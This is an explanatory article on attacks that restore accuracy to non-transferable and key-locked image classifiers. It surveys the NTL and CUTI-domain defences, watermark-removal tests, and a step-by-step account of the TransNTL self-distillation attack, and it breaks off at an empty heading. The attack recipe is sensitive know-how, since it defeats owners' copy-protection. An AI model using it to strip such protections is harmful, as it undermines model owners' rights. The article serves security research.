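# Attacks that restore the performance of non-transferable and locked models

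## What are non-transferable and locked models, and what does it mean to restore one?

Non-transferable learning (NTL) trains a neural network to work on one kind of data and fail on another. *Non-Transferable Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) introduced it as a way to protect intellectual property. Developing a good model takes a lot of data, hardware and expert time, and anyone who gets a copy can normally use it for whatever they like. An NTL model is meant to be nearly useless outside the uses its owner intended. Locked models, which are closely related, work normally only for someone who supplies a secret key, trigger or password.

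Restoring a non-transferable or locked model means getting it to perform well again on the inputs it was trained to fail on, without the owner's consent. Most experiments on restoration use small image classifiers.

An image classifier takes a picture and produces one raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and ship become about 67%, 24% and 9%. Training adjusts the network's weights (the numbers inside it) to lower a loss, which is a single number that measures how wrong the answers are. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability on the correct class. In this example, the loss is 0.41 if the picture shows a cat and 2.41 if it shows a ship. Kullback-Leibler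 (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and it equals cross-entropy when the correct distribution puts all its probability on one class.

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further, usually on a small set of new examples. Distillation trains a model to match another model's output probabilities, typically with KL divergence as the loss. Self-distillation uses a model's own outputs on some inputs as the target for its outputs on others.

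### Permitted and blocked data

In this literature, a domain is a set of data with a common look or origin. The owner wants the model to work on the permitted domain (called the source or authorized domain in papers) and to fail on the blocked domain (the target or unauthorized domain). The two domains normally contain the same kinds of objects but differ in appearance.

The standard example uses two public collections of small colour photographs, CIFAR-10 and STL-10. Each has ten classes of animals and vehicles, nine of which they share; CIFAR-10 has frogs where STL-10 has monkeys. CIFAR-10 images are 32 by 32 pixels and STL-10 images are 96 by 96. Experimenters usually resize them all to 64 by 64, which enlarges the CIFAR-10 images and shrinks the STL-10 ones, so the two sets still differ in sharpness.

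Hong, Shen and Liu (2024), in *Your Transferability Barrier is Fragile*, trained a network normally on CIFAR-10. It correctly classified 86.6% of CIFAR-10 test pictures and 68.5% of STL-10 pictures, although it had seen no STL-10 data in training. NTL is designed to remove this ordinary generalisation. With CIFAR-10 as the permitted domain and STL-10 as the blocked one, their NTL model scored 84.1% on CIFAR-10 and 10.1% on STL-10.

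### The training objective

Nearly every method in this family is a variation on one formula:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{permitted}}\big[L(f_\theta(x),y)\big]\;-\;\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{blocked}}\big[L(f_\theta(x),y)\big]$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$, $x$ is an image, $y$ is its correct label, and $L$ is a loss such as KL divergence. The first term is the ordinary training loss on the permitted domain. The second term has a minus sign, so minimizing the total pushes up the loss on the blocked domain. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. At zero the formula reduces to normal training, and a large value hurts performance more on the blocked domain but risks hurting it on the permitted one.

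The second term is subtracted and has no upper limit, so it can grow until it outweighs the first. Wang and colleagues therefore cap it. In the simpler of their two versions, the total is $L_S - \min(\beta, \alpha L_A)$, where $L_S$ and $L_A$ are the permitted and blocked losses, $\alpha$ is 0.1 and $\beta$ is 1. Raising the blocked loss above 10 does not lower the total any further. If that loss is cross-entropy, 10 corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 22,000 on the correct class, so training can make the network confidently wrong rather than just uncertain.

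They saw a weakness in this version. The objective might change only the last few layers, the ones that turn internal features into a class, and leave the features themselves intact. An attacker with a few labelled blocked examples could then repair those last layers cheaply. Their full objective multiplies the blocked loss by a measure of how far apart the network's internal features for the two domains lie (the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD), and caps that as well:

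$$L_{ntl} = L_S - \min(\beta,\; \alpha\, L_A\, L_{dis}), \qquad L_{dis} = \min(\beta',\; \alpha' \cdot \text{MMD})$$

This pushes apart the model's features for permitted and blocked pictures, as well as its answers. The designers therefore considered fine-tuning attacks from the first paper on.

Later methods mostly change the second term. The survey and benchmark *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning* (Hong, Xiang and Liu, 2025) divides them into those that maximise an error and those that minimise the distance to a deliberately wrong answer. Maximising an error can fail to converge, but CUTI-domain still does it, both on blocked pictures and on an artificial intermediate domain that combines their content with the style of permitted ones. H-NTL minimises a distance instead, training the network to respond only to style on blocked pictures. SOPHON also trains towards a wrong answer,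 and it simulates an attacker's fine-tuning during the owner's training.

### When the owner does not know what to block

The formula needs examples from the blocked domain. When the owner has them, the method is called target-specified. When the owner wants the model to fail on everything outside the permitted domain, there is no such dataset to collect, so the owner generates substitute examples from the permitted data and applies the same objective. This method is called source-only.

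Wang and colleagues do this with a generative adversarial network, a pair of networks in which a generator learns to produce pictures that a discriminator cannot tell from real ones. They train it on the permitted domain, then push the generator away from that domain in five steps of increasing distance, with a constraint that keeps each picture recognisable as its class. They repeat this in four directions, freezing a larger part of the generator each time so that the results do not all drift the same way. Other methods use stand-ins that take less computation to make, such as heavily blurred or colour-distorted copies of permitted images.

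Source-only training simulates the blocked domain, so it can fail to block the real one. Wang and colleagues trained models on SYN-D, a set of synthetic digit images, and tested them on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. A normally trained network scored 60.4% on MNIST. Target-specified training, which used MNIST data, lowered this to 10.7%, but source-only training lowered it only to 39.2%. This is one of the worst cases, since accuracy on most of their other pairs of digit sets was near 10% with either method. Still, it shows that a model can keep some of its performance on a blocked domain even before an attack.

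### What owners use it for

Ownership verification gives an owner evidence that a suspect model is a copy. The owner adds a faint pattern to the permitted pictures and treats the patterned copies as the blocked domain. In Wang and colleagues' version, the pattern raises the red value of every pixel in an even row or an even column. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network scored 89.2% on clean pictures and 81.7% on patterned ones, while their NTL network scored 88.9% and 14.8%. A model that wasn't copied would not show such a large gap. Restoring the NTL model gives an attacker no new ability, since it already worked on clean pictures, but it removes the evidence of copying.

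Applicability authorization reverses this arrangement. The permitted domain consists of pictures with the pattern, and the blocked domain consists of the same pictures without it, plus generated neighbours with and without it. The model should then work only on data that the owner has stamped. With stamped CIFAR-10 as the permitted domain, the model in the same paper scored 85.9% on stamped CIFAR-10 and 11.5% on unstamped CIFAR-10. It also scored 42.3% on stamped STL-10, so the stamp partly unlocked the model even on data outside the permitted domain. Here a successful attacker does gain the use of the model on data the owner never approved.

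In their 2025 survey, Hong and colleagues suggest that non-transferability could also be used to defend a language model's safety training, with harmless queries as the permitted domain and harmful ones as the blocked domain. Their benchmark covers only image classifiers.

### Locks with a key

An NTL model's behaviour depends on what the data looks like, so any CIFAR-10 picture gets a proper answer, whoever sends it, whereas a locked model's behaviour depends on something the user holds. Wang and colleagues mention two earlier locking schemes, one that encrypts every weight with a secret key and one that derives the key from the hardware fingerprint of a particular device. They object that such schemes let an authorized user apply the model to any data, and that a leaked key unlocks everything. A trigger patch is a middle case, because the secret is part of the picture and the model depends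 on it through training rather than encryption. Wang and colleagues leave open how hard their patch would be to forge. Similarly, a password-locked language model shows its full ability only when the prompt contains a secret string. To compare attacks, one can treat inputs without the key, patch or password as the blocked domain, though an attacker on a locked model can also try to find the key, a shortcut that NTL does not offer.

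### What an attacker may hold

How alarming an attack is depends heavily on what it needs. The possible resources, in the usual order, are these:

1. Outputs only. The attacker sends inputs to a model behind an online service and reads the results, which is called black-box access. The attacker studied by Xiang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking the Non-Transferable Barrier via Test-Time Data Disguising*, sees the full logits, which is more than a service has to return.
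2. The weights. With white-box access the attacker holds the model itself and can fine-tune it.
3. A few labelled examples from the permitted domain. A legitimate customer would have these as a matter of course.
4. Unlabelled data from the blocked domain. Anyone who wants to use the model on blocked pictures presumably has some of those pictures, so this asks for little.
5. Labelled data from the blocked domain. Hong and colleagues call this a strong assumption in the 2025 survey, since labels cost money and may not exist.

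Attacks differ in the model access and the data they need. The black-box attack by Xiang and colleagues works without access to the weights, but it needs some unlabelled pictures from the blocked domain and 1% of the permitted training data. TransNTL, from the 2024 paper by Hong and colleagues, needs the weights and 10% of the permitted data, but nothing from the blocked domain. Wang and colleagues trained on 8,000 pictures per domain, and at that size 10% is 800 pictures and 1% is 80.

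### Measuring a restoration

The lowest accuracy to expect from a blocked model is about chance level. With ten equally common classes, guessing gets 10% right, and so does a network that gives every picture the same label. Blocked accuracies of 9.8% and 11.0% therefore both mean that the model is useless on that domain. For VisDA, a twelve-class dataset that pairs computer renderings of objects with photographs of them, chance level is about 8%.

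The ceiling for restoration is the supervised reference, the accuracy that the same network reaches on the blocked domain after normal training on the permitted one. For CIFAR-10 and STL-10 in the 2024 paper, it is the 68.5% given above. For VisDA, with renderings permitted and photographs blocked, it is 34.0%, so an attack that brought a blocked model back to 30% would have recovered most of what NTL removed.

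The third thing to look at is permitted accuracy after the attack, because an attack can raise blocked accuracy but ruin the model on the data it was built for. Someone who cares only about the blocked domain may not mind, but a customer who wants one model for both will. The 2025 benchmark also reports a combined score from the defender's side, the average of permitted accuracy and 100 minus blocked accuracy. On the 2024 figures, an untouched NTL model scores 87, a model fully restored to the supervised reference scores 59, and a network so badly damaged that it guesses on both domains scores 50. By that score, ruining the model is a worse breach than restoring it, so the two accuracies are more informative when reported separately.

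The from-scratch baseline is a network trained on the attacker's data without using the protected model. Suppose an attacker fine-tunes a blocked model on 800 labelled STL-10 pictures and reaches 60% accuracy. If the baseline reaches 60% with the same pictures, the protected model contributed nothing, and the block arguably worked. The baseline should start from public weights trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, rather than from random weights, because Wang and colleagues started all their networks from such weights and an attacker can download them too. The attack tables in the 2025 benchmark include no from-scratch baseline with either kind of starting weights.

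To compare attacks across datasets one can compute a recovered fraction:

$$\text{recovered fraction} = \frac{\text{blocked accuracy after the attack} - \text{blocked accuracy before it}}{\text{supervised reference} - \text{blocked accuracy before the attack}}$$

In the CIFAR-10 to STL-10 case, TransNTL raised the NTL model's accuracy on STL-10 from 10.1% to 49.7%, while its accuracy on CIFAR-10, the permitted domain, fell from 84.1% to 82.5%. Dividing the 39.6-point gain by 58.4 gives a restored fraction of 68%. On VisDA, the same attack raised an NTL model's accuracy by only 17.0 points, from 5.5% to 22.5%, but the restored fraction was still 60% (17.0 divided by 28.5).

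This fraction is calculated from published accuracies rather than taken from the papers. Noise in those accuracies affects it, and it becomes unreliable when there was little accuracy to recover. On DomainNet, a harder image collection in the 2025 benchmark, the supervised reference reaches only 9.9% on the blocked domain and the NTL model 1.4%, so an error of one point in the attacked accuracy would change the fraction by about 12 points. The fraction can also exceed 100%, because an attacker who trains on labelled blocked data uses images that the supervised reference was not trained on.

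## Why did the first tests conclude that the block was secure?

Wang and colleagues, who designed NTL, attacked it themselves before they published it. They had proposed it partly as a better kind of watermark, meaning a hidden behaviour that lets an owner recognise a stolen copy. Researchers had already developed ways to remove watermarks, and Wang and colleagues tried six of them on their NTL models, but none restored the blocked accuracy.

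In an ordinary watermark of this type, the owner trains the network to give assigned wrong labels to a set of trigger pictures. The network memorises these pictures separately from its main task, and further training on ordinary pictures tends to erase that memory, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Removal succeeds if the network stops reacting to the trigger and still classifies ordinary pictures well. For an NTL model, no longer reacting to the trigger would mean classifying the patched pictures used for ownership verification with normal accuracy.

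### The six removal methods

The fine-tuning methods trained for 200 epochs (passes through the data) on 30% of the training set, which is 2,400 pictures if the percentage refers to the 8,000 permitted ones. The table gives the percentage accuracy of an NTL model for which clean CIFAR-10 pictures are permitted and patched ones are blocked.

| Method | What the attacker does | Clean | Patched |
|---|---|---|---|
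| No attack | | 88.9 | 14.8 |
| FTAL (fine-tune all layers) | Fine-tunes the whole network | 89.0 | 13.5 |
| RTAL (retrain all layers) | Resets the classifier at the top of the network to random weights, then fine-tunes everything | 88.8 | 14.9 |
| EWC (elastic weight consolidation) | Estimates how much each weight matters to the network's answers and adjusts the size of the fine-tuning steps to match | 89.4 | 15.0 |
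| AU (augmentation with unlabelled data) | Has the model label pictures from similar domains, then fine-tunes on an equal mix of these and training pictures | 89.5 | 14.8 |
| Overwriting | Trains in a new watermark, a white 3-by-3-pixel square in the corner of one training picture in fifteen | 88.8 | 14.3 |
| Pruning | Deletes 70% of the weights | 79.2 | 12.9 |

The results were much the same on the other seven datasets. Across all 48 combinations of method and dataset, patched accuracy never rose above 16.3%, and the largest gain was 3.0 points. Normally trained networks scored between 81.7% and 99.5% on the same patched pictures, so there was plenty of accuracy to recover. Pruning mostly damaged the model. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, it cut clean accuracy from 89.0% to 56.7% and left patched accuracy at 9.7%.

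Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), a different group, designed CUTI-domain and tested it with the same settings. They ran every method except pruning, again on patched images, and reported a larger mean drop in accuracy for CUTI-domain than for NTL (83.4 against 79.4), which made the newer block look stronger.

The NTL paper argued that the block resisted the attacks because the wrong answers depend on features peculiar to the blocked domain. These have little to do with the features the network uses for its main task, so relearning that task leaves the wrong answers unchanged. This is plausible, but it also means that the attacks hardly affected the behavior they were supposed to repair. Only AU uses natural pictures from outside the permitted domain, and it labels them with the protected model. Wherever the block extends to those pictures, the labels are wrong and fine-tuning on them reinforces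 the block.

### Why fine-tuning on permitted data does so little

FTAL is the simplest of these attacks and the easiest to analyse. The attacker holds a small set $D_c$ of labelled permitted pictures and minimises the usual cross-entropy loss on it:

$$L_{ft} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_c}\big[L_{ce}(f_\theta(x),y)\big]$$

Training changes each weight according to its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as the weight changes. For softmax and cross-entropy, the gradient for a weight $w$ is

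$$\frac{\partial L_{ce}}{\partial w} = \sum_k (p_k - y_k)\,\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial w}$$

where $z_k$ is the logit for class $k$, $p_k$ is its probability, and $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Take a picture of a cat to which the network assigns 67% cat, 24% dog and 9% ship. The factors $p_k - y_k$ are −0.33, 0.24 and 0.09, so a training step raises the cat logit and lowers the other two. If the network already gives "cat" a probability of 0.99, the factor on that logit is only −0.01, and the factors on the other logits add up to 0.01. The picture has almost nothing left to teach.

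The model already classifies most of the attacker's pictures correctly, because they come from the set on which the owner trained it. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, the blocked models classified at least 99% of their CIFAR-10 and VisDA training pictures correctly. If the network gives the correct class of a blocked picture a probability of 1 in 22,000, the factor on that class's logit is almost −1, a hundred times the size it would be at a probability of 99%. But an attacker who has only permitted pictures never computes that larger gradient.

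Small gradients are only part of the reason. Wang and colleagues trained their models with Adam, an optimiser that scales each step by the recent size of the gradient, so an attacker who also uses Adam can still move the weights with tiny gradients. RTAL also avoids the problem at first, because a classifier with random weights gets most pictures wrong and produces large gradients. Even so, when Hong and colleagues ran RTAL on an NTL model with CIFAR-10 permitted and STL-10 blocked, accuracy on STL-10 stayed at 10.1%.

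The more basic reason is that $L_{ft}$ has no term for the blocked domain. Suppose two networks produce identical outputs on every permitted picture, but one also classifies STL-10 pictures well while the other gives them all the same label. Their losses are equal, so minimising the loss does not push the second network towards the first. Fine-tuning might still restore some blocked accuracy as a side effect of changing weights that both domains share, but this hardly ever happened in the FTAL runs.

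RTAL can fail even if the network's internal features still contain useful information about blocked pictures. The new classifier learns only from the features of permitted pictures, and NTL training has, by design, moved the features of blocked pictures to a different region. A classifier trained on no examples from that region can misclassify blocked pictures even if their classes are still separate there.

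### A second round with stronger methods

Hong and colleagues needed competitors for their own attack, TransNTL, and so tested six removal methods against both NTL and CUTI-domain. Each attacker got 10% of the permitted data, a third of the earlier share. They wrote their own versions of FTAL and RTAL, and took the other four methods from existing implementations. Those four mostly come from research on backdoors, which are hidden triggers that a malicious supplier plants in a network:

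- Fine-pruning (FP) removes neurons that stay quiet on clean pictures, where a backdoor could be hiding, and then fine-tunes the network.
- Neural attention distillation (NAD) fine-tunes a copy of the model on clean pictures to act as a teacher. It then trains the original so that its attention maps, which show the parts of a picture that activate a layer most strongly, match the teacher's.
- Implicit backdoor adversarial unlearning (i-BAU) searches for a small change to the input pictures that causes as many errors as possible, trains the network to answer correctly despite the change, and repeats.
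- FT-SAM combines fine-tuning with sharpness-aware minimisation. At each step it nudges the weights in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights.

The table shows permitted accuracy, then blocked accuracy, for some of their models. The first domain named in each column is the permitted one.

| | NTL, CIFAR-10 to STL-10 | CUTI-domain, CIFAR-10 to STL-10 | CUTI-domain, STL-10 to CIFAR-10 | CUTI-domain, VisDA renderings to photographs | CUTI-domain, VisDA clean to patched |
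|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised reference | 86.6 / 68.5 | 86.6 / 68.5 | 91.0 / 62.4 | 95.2 / 34.0 | 95.2 / 94.0 |
| No attack | 84.1 / 10.1 | 84.3 / 9.9 | 88.1 / 10.2 | 93.3 / 10.3 | 95.1 / 17.6 |
| FTAL | 84.6 / 10.1 | 84.6 / 9.9 | 88.2 / 10.2 | 93.1 / 10.3 | 94.3 / 16.7 |
| RTAL | 82.2 / 10.1 | 82.6 / 9.9 | 85.6 / 10.2 | 91.0 / 10.7 | 93.4 / 26.8 |
| FP | 82.3 / 10.4 | 82.7 / 10.0 | 84.4 / 10.5 | 91.1 / 13.3 | 92.9 / 27.4 |
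| NAD | 81.2 / 10.1 | 83.9 / 9.9 | 84.3 / 50.4 | 89.0 / 25.4 | 92.4 / 61.7 |
| i-BAU | 80.5 / 10.2 | 77.0 / 17.7 | 83.5 / 36.5 | 88.4 / 15.1 | 90.8 / 21.0 |
| FT-SAM | 76.1 / 14.7 | 78.9 / 26.7 | 86.3 / 11.4 | 28.4 / 11.0 | 87.5 / 83.2 |

Most attacks still failed. The full set has 108 runs on 18 blocked models, including some built for applicability authorization. In 87 runs, blocked accuracy rose by 10 points or less. FTAL never raised it by more than 2.6 points.

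The remaining 21 runs are harder to reconcile with the earlier conclusion. In a CUTI-domain model with STL-10 permitted and CIFAR-10 blocked, NAD raised accuracy on the blocked pictures from 10.2% to 50.4%, a recovered fraction of 77%, while permitted accuracy fell by only 3.8 points. In another CUTI-domain model, FT-SAM raised accuracy on patched VisDA pictures from 17.6% to 83.2%, a recovered fraction of 86%. That attack cut the gap between clean and patched accuracy, which the owner uses as evidence of copying, from 77.5 points to 4.3, compared with 1.2 for an ordinary network. Both groups of designers had tested this kind of block and found it secure.

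FT-SAM was the most successful method, gaining more than 10 points on 8 of the 18 models, followed by NAD, which did so on 5. The gradient argument may explain why FT-SAM can work where FTAL cannot. FT-SAM moves the weights to a point where the model fits the permitted pictures less well, and i-BAU does something similar by altering the pictures, so both produce errors to learn from. Neither method targets the blocked domain, so any benefit there is a by-product, which may be why the results vary so much from model to model. TransNTL deliberately disturbs both the weights and the pictures.

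The CUTI-domain blocks also failed more often than the NTL ones. On models with a natural blocked domain rather than a patched one, six runs gained more than 10 points, five of them against CUTI-domain. The earlier tests had ranked CUTI-domain as the more secure of the two.

### What the failed attacks can establish

Some attacks failed because of badly chosen settings rather than a strong block. On the VisDA model that Hong and colleagues trained with NTL, NAD cut permitted accuracy from 94.0% to 9.0% and left blocked accuracy at 7.7%, so the network could no longer classify anything. Such a run provides no evidence about the block. Using less data could also help the attack. With CIFAR-10 permitted and STL-10 blocked, FT-SAM brought a CUTI-domain model to 26.7% on the blocked pictures with 10% of the permitted data and to 43.0% with only 5%, although the 5% run lowered permitted accuracy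 to 54.7%. A serious attacker would try several settings and keep the best one.

The same method can also give different results when different groups run it. Wang and colleagues reported that RTAL raised their NTL model's accuracy on patched VisDA pictures from 15.4% to 15.7%, using 30% of the training data. Hong and colleagues' version raised their model's accuracy from 16.3% to 33.4%, using 10%. The two groups may have used different networks, and small choices in the fine-tuning could also matter.

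A larger problem is that the removal methods were designed to erase a small memorised association. An NTL block is not small, because the owner trains on as many blocked pictures as permitted ones and builds the block into the features as well as the answers. FTAL's failure to erase it shows only that the block does not behave like an old-fashioned watermark. Neither of the first two papers on non-transferable models tried an adaptive attack, which is one designed with knowledge of the defence.

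It is reasonable to assume that a thief will use only permitted data if the thief doesn't know that a secret patch exists. The assumption is less reasonable when the blocked domain is a natural one such as STL-10. Wang and colleagues reported no test of an attack that used labelled examples from the blocked domain, although they had designed their full objective to resist one. They also predicted, without testing, that methods for adapting a model to unlabelled data from a new domain would fail.

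So the early tests supported only the claim that six particular removal methods did not work on patched pictures. Testing a defence only against attacks designed for another purpose cannot show that it is secure, because a thief can choose a different method. The security of the CUTI-domain model on patched VisDA pictures should therefore be judged by the 83.2% that FT-SAM reached, even though FTAL left the same model at 16.7%.

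## How does TransNTL restore a blocked domain using only permitted data?

Fine-tuning a blocked model on permitted pictures does little, because the model already classifies them correctly. TransNTL, the attack that Hong and colleagues designed for non-transferable models, instead uses altered pictures that the model misclassifies. The attacker adds noise or blur to a few permitted pictures and trains the model to classify the altered copies the way it classifies the originals. This restores much of the accuracy on the blocked domain without using any pictures from it.

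### Blocked models also fail on noisy permitted pictures

Hong and colleagues first tested NTL and CUTI-domain models on third-party domains, meaning data with the same classes as the permitted and blocked domains but a different appearance from both. Models that blocked only STL-10 did much worse on third-party data than a normally trained network, even though an owner who blocks only STL-10 has no reason to want failures elsewhere. The table gives the percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 images with random (Gaussian) noise added to every pixel, for models with CIFAR-10 permitted and STL-10 blocked.

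| Standard deviation of the noise | Normal network | NTL | CUTI-domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100.0 | 56.0 | 65.8 |
| 0.1 | 97.4 | 9.6 | 10.3 |
| 0.2 | 79.5 | 9.6 | 9.8 |
| 0.3 | 56.6 | 9.6 | 9.8 |

The noisy pictures seem to be training pictures, since the normal network scores 100% at the lowest noise level but only 86.6% on test pictures. Without noise, all three networks classified at least 99.6% of the training pictures correctly. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a person would notice noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 but could still easily recognize the picture. This noise lowers the normal network's accuracy by less than 3 percentage points and each blocked model's by about 90.

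The size of the effect depends on the model and the data. When VisDA renderings were permitted and photographs were blocked, the normal network scored 94.0% under noise of 0.2, the NTL model 76.6% and the CUTI-domain model 12.9%. Other alterations also do some harm. After five randomly chosen strong edits from a standard image-augmentation set, the normal CIFAR-10 network scored 74.9%, the CUTI-domain model 55.0% and the NTL model 41.1%.

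Non-transferable training also lowers accuracy on natural data that the owner never tried to block. In one test, Hong and colleagues permitted MNIST and blocked MNIST-M, which puts the same handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds. On the house numbers of SVHN, a normal network trained on MNIST scored 37.9%, the NTL model 12.3% and the CUTI-domain model 10.0%. Results on the synthetic digits of SYN-D were similar.

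Hong and colleagues found a pattern in the wrong answers on noisy pictures. They measured a network's confidence by its largest logit for a picture. A normal network becomes less confident as the noise grows, but the NTL and CUTI-domain models become more confident, as they also are on blocked pictures. These models also put nearly all such pictures into one class. An NTL model with STL-10 blocked gives every STL-10 picture the same label, and it tends to give that label to slightly noisy CIFAR-10 pictures as well. Hong and colleagues call this label the implicit target-domain class. The owner doesn't choose it, since the objective only rewards wrong answers on blocked pictures, and giving them all the same label is enough to reduce accuracy to chance.

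Predicting a single class is the more dependable of the two symptoms. In networks with batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers during training, the CUTI-domain models produced much smaller logits but still tended to assign third-party pictures to the same class as blocked ones.

### Does the shape of the loss explain it?

Hong and colleagues explain the failures with loss landscapes, which plot how the loss changes as the weights move away from their trained values. The trained network is in a sharp minimum if a small move raises the loss a lot, and in a flat minimum if the loss hardly changes. Networks in flat minima tend to generalise better to data unlike their training data.

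In the plots, the blocked models are at an extremely sharp loss minimum on permitted data and a relatively flat one on blocked data. Hong and colleagues conclude that, of the two tasks in NTL training, only misclassification generalises. The models therefore treat a picture that is neither a clean permitted picture nor a blocked one as if it were blocked.

The plots look the same for NTL and CUTI-domain on four pairs of datasets, so the pattern is probably real. The evidence that this pattern causes the failure is weaker. The plots include no normally trained network, so they don't show how sharp an ordinary minimum on the same data would be. Steepness also depends partly on the scale of the weights. Multiplying the signals leaving a layer by ten and dividing them by ten in the next layer makes the landscape look different without changing any of the network's answers. The plots also show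 what happens when the weights change, whereas the failure occurs when the pictures change.

*When Data-Free Knowledge Distillation Meets Non-Transferable Teacher* (2025), which studies copying NTL models by distillation without the original data, tested how their predictions respond to changes in the pictures. It applied PGD, an attack that searches for tiny pixel changes that alter a network's prediction, to networks with CIFAR-10 permitted and STL-10 blocked, and counted how often the predicted label stayed the same. The NTL models were very robust on the blocked pictures, so their wrong answers are stable, as the flat landscape would suggest. But a network trained to put the blocked domain in an assigned class, much like an ordinary backdoor, was also more robust on blocked pictures than on permitted ones. This suggests that much of the stability may come from giving everything in a region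 the same answer.

A simpler explanation, which doesn't involve loss landscapes, is that the owner trains only on clean permitted pictures and blocked pictures. A network can satisfy the objective by recognising the clean permitted pictures and giving one class to everything else, and the training doesn't penalise it for treating noisy permitted pictures the same way. With CIFAR-10 permitted and STL-10 blocked, the noisy pictures may also resemble the blocked ones. Enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures lack the fine detail of STL-10 pictures, and noise adds fine detail. A network that uses fine detail to tell the two sets apart would treat a noisy CIFAR-10 picture as an STL-10 one. Nobody seems to have tested this.

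TransNTL works under either explanation because it requires only that the model treat altered permitted pictures and blocked pictures alike. Correcting the model's answers on the altered pictures then also corrects its answers on the blocked ones.

### The attack step by step

The attacker holds the blocked model $f_\theta$ and a small labelled sample $D_c$ of permitted pictures. Hong and colleagues describe three families of alterations, or perturbations:

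$$p(x) = \begin{cases} x + \delta & \text{(noise)} \\ x \odot (1+\delta) & \text{(speckle)} \\ x \otimes k & \text{(blur)} \end{cases}$$

Noise adds a random amount $\delta$ to each pixel. Speckle multiplies each pixel by one plus a random amount, so bright pixels change more than dark ones and black pixels stay black. Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, using weights from a small grid $k$. The main experiments use one perturbation of each kind, with random amounts drawn from a normal distribution written as $N(0, 0.1)$ and a 5-by-5 grid for the blur.

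The central step is self-distillation. The model's prediction on the clean picture serves as the target for its prediction on the perturbed copy:

$$L_{sd} = \max_{p \in P}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_c}\big[L_{kl}(f_\theta(p(x)),\, f_\theta(x))\big]$$

Here $P$ is the set of perturbations and $L_{kl}$ is the KL divergence. Distillation normally computes this divergence as $\sum_k q_k \ln (q_k/\hat{q}_k)$, where $q$ is the clean prediction and $\hat{q}$ is the perturbed one.

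Suppose the network assigns a clean picture of a cat the probabilities 0.90 for cat, 0.05 for dog and 0.05 for ship, and that "ship" is the class it gives to blocked pictures. For a noisy copy it gives 0.02, 0.02 and 0.96. The divergence is

$$0.90\ln\frac{0.90}{0.02} + 0.05\ln\frac{0.05}{0.02} + 0.05\ln\frac{0.05}{0.96} = 3.426 + 0.046 - 0.148 \approx 3.32$$

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. If training moves the noisy prediction to 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10, the divergence falls to about 0.04.

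The example also shows why this attack gives the model a large error to learn from when plain fine-tuning doesn't. With the clean prediction held fixed as the target, the gradient for each logit of the noisy copy is the noisy probability minus the clean one. The gradients are −0.88 for cat, −0.03 for dog and +0.91 for ship, which push the model strongly towards "cat" and away from "ship". In plain fine-tuning, a clean picture that the model classifies with 99% confidence gives a gradient of only about 0.01. The attacker can therefore use a noisy copy of a permitted picture to get the large error that a blocked picture would have given.

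The maximum in the formula selects the perturbation with the highest average divergence on the current batch of images. If the divergence is 3.32 for noise, 1.50 for speckle and 0.20 for blur, that step trains on noise alone. Once the divergence for noise falls below that for speckle, training switches to speckle. The attacker doesn't have to know which perturbation best resembles the blocked domain.

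Self-distillation can't do the job alone. A network that calls every picture a ship has identical predictions on clean and perturbed copies, so its divergence is zero. The attack therefore keeps the ordinary cross-entropy loss $L_{ft}$ on the labelled clean pictures, which holds the targets close to the correct answers:

$$L_{irft} = L_{ft} + \lambda_{sd} L_{sd}$$

The subscript stands for impairment-repair fine-tuning, and Hong and colleagues set the weight $\lambda_{sd}$ to 0.2.

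The last ingredient is sharpness-aware minimisation, which FT-SAM, one of the older removal methods, also uses. If blocked models sit in a sharp minimum on permitted data, flattening it should help the normal task to spread to other data. The sharpness is the largest rise in the loss within a small distance of the current weights:

$$L_{sharp} = \max_{\|T_\theta^{-1}\epsilon\|_2 \le \rho} \big\{ L_{irft}(\theta+\epsilon) - L_{irft}(\theta) \big\}$$

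Here $\epsilon$ is a change to the weights, $\rho$ limits its size, and $T_\theta$ is a diagonal matrix containing the absolute value of each weight. Adding $L_{sharp}$ to $L_{irft}$ cancels the subtracted term, so the whole attack minimises the worst loss in the neighbourhood:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\|T_\theta^{-1}\epsilon\|_2 \le \rho} L_{irft}(\theta+\epsilon)$$

Finding the exact worst point would take too long, so the attack approximates it. Substituting $\tilde\epsilon = T_\theta^{-1}\epsilon$ turns the limit into a plain one, $\|\tilde\epsilon\|_2 \le \rho$. For small changes, the loss is roughly $L_{irft}(\theta) + \tilde\epsilon^\top T_\theta \nabla L_{irft}(\theta)$, which is largest when $\tilde\epsilon$ points along $T_\theta \nabla L_{irft}(\theta)$ and has length $\rho$. Multiplying by $T_\theta$ to get back to $\epsilon$ gives

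$$\epsilon^* \approx \rho\, \frac{T_\theta^2 \nabla L_{irft}(\theta)}{\|T_\theta \nabla L_{irft}(\theta)\|_2}$$

$T_\theta$ lets large weights move further than small ones. In a network with only two weights, 2.0 and 0.1, each with a gradient of 1, the attack's value of $\rho = 0.5$ moves the larger weight by about 1.0 and the smaller by 0.0025. This scaling makes the sharpness measure independent of how the network divides its scale between layers, which removes one of the objections to the landscape plots.

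Put together, one update runs as follows:

1. Take a batch of 32 labelled permitted pictures and compute the cross-entropy loss on them.
2. Make a noisy, a speckled and a blurred version of the batch, measure the average divergence of each from the clean predictions, and keep the largest.
3. Combine the two losses, compute the gradient, and use it to find $\epsilon^*$.
4. Move the weights to $\theta + \epsilon^*$ and compute the combined loss and its gradient again there.
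5. Apply that second gradient to the original weights $\theta$.

Hong and colleagues repeated this for up to 200 epochs with the Adam optimiser. With 800 images, each epoch has 25 updates, so training takes at most 5,000 updates, a small job for a single graphics card.

### How much accuracy comes back

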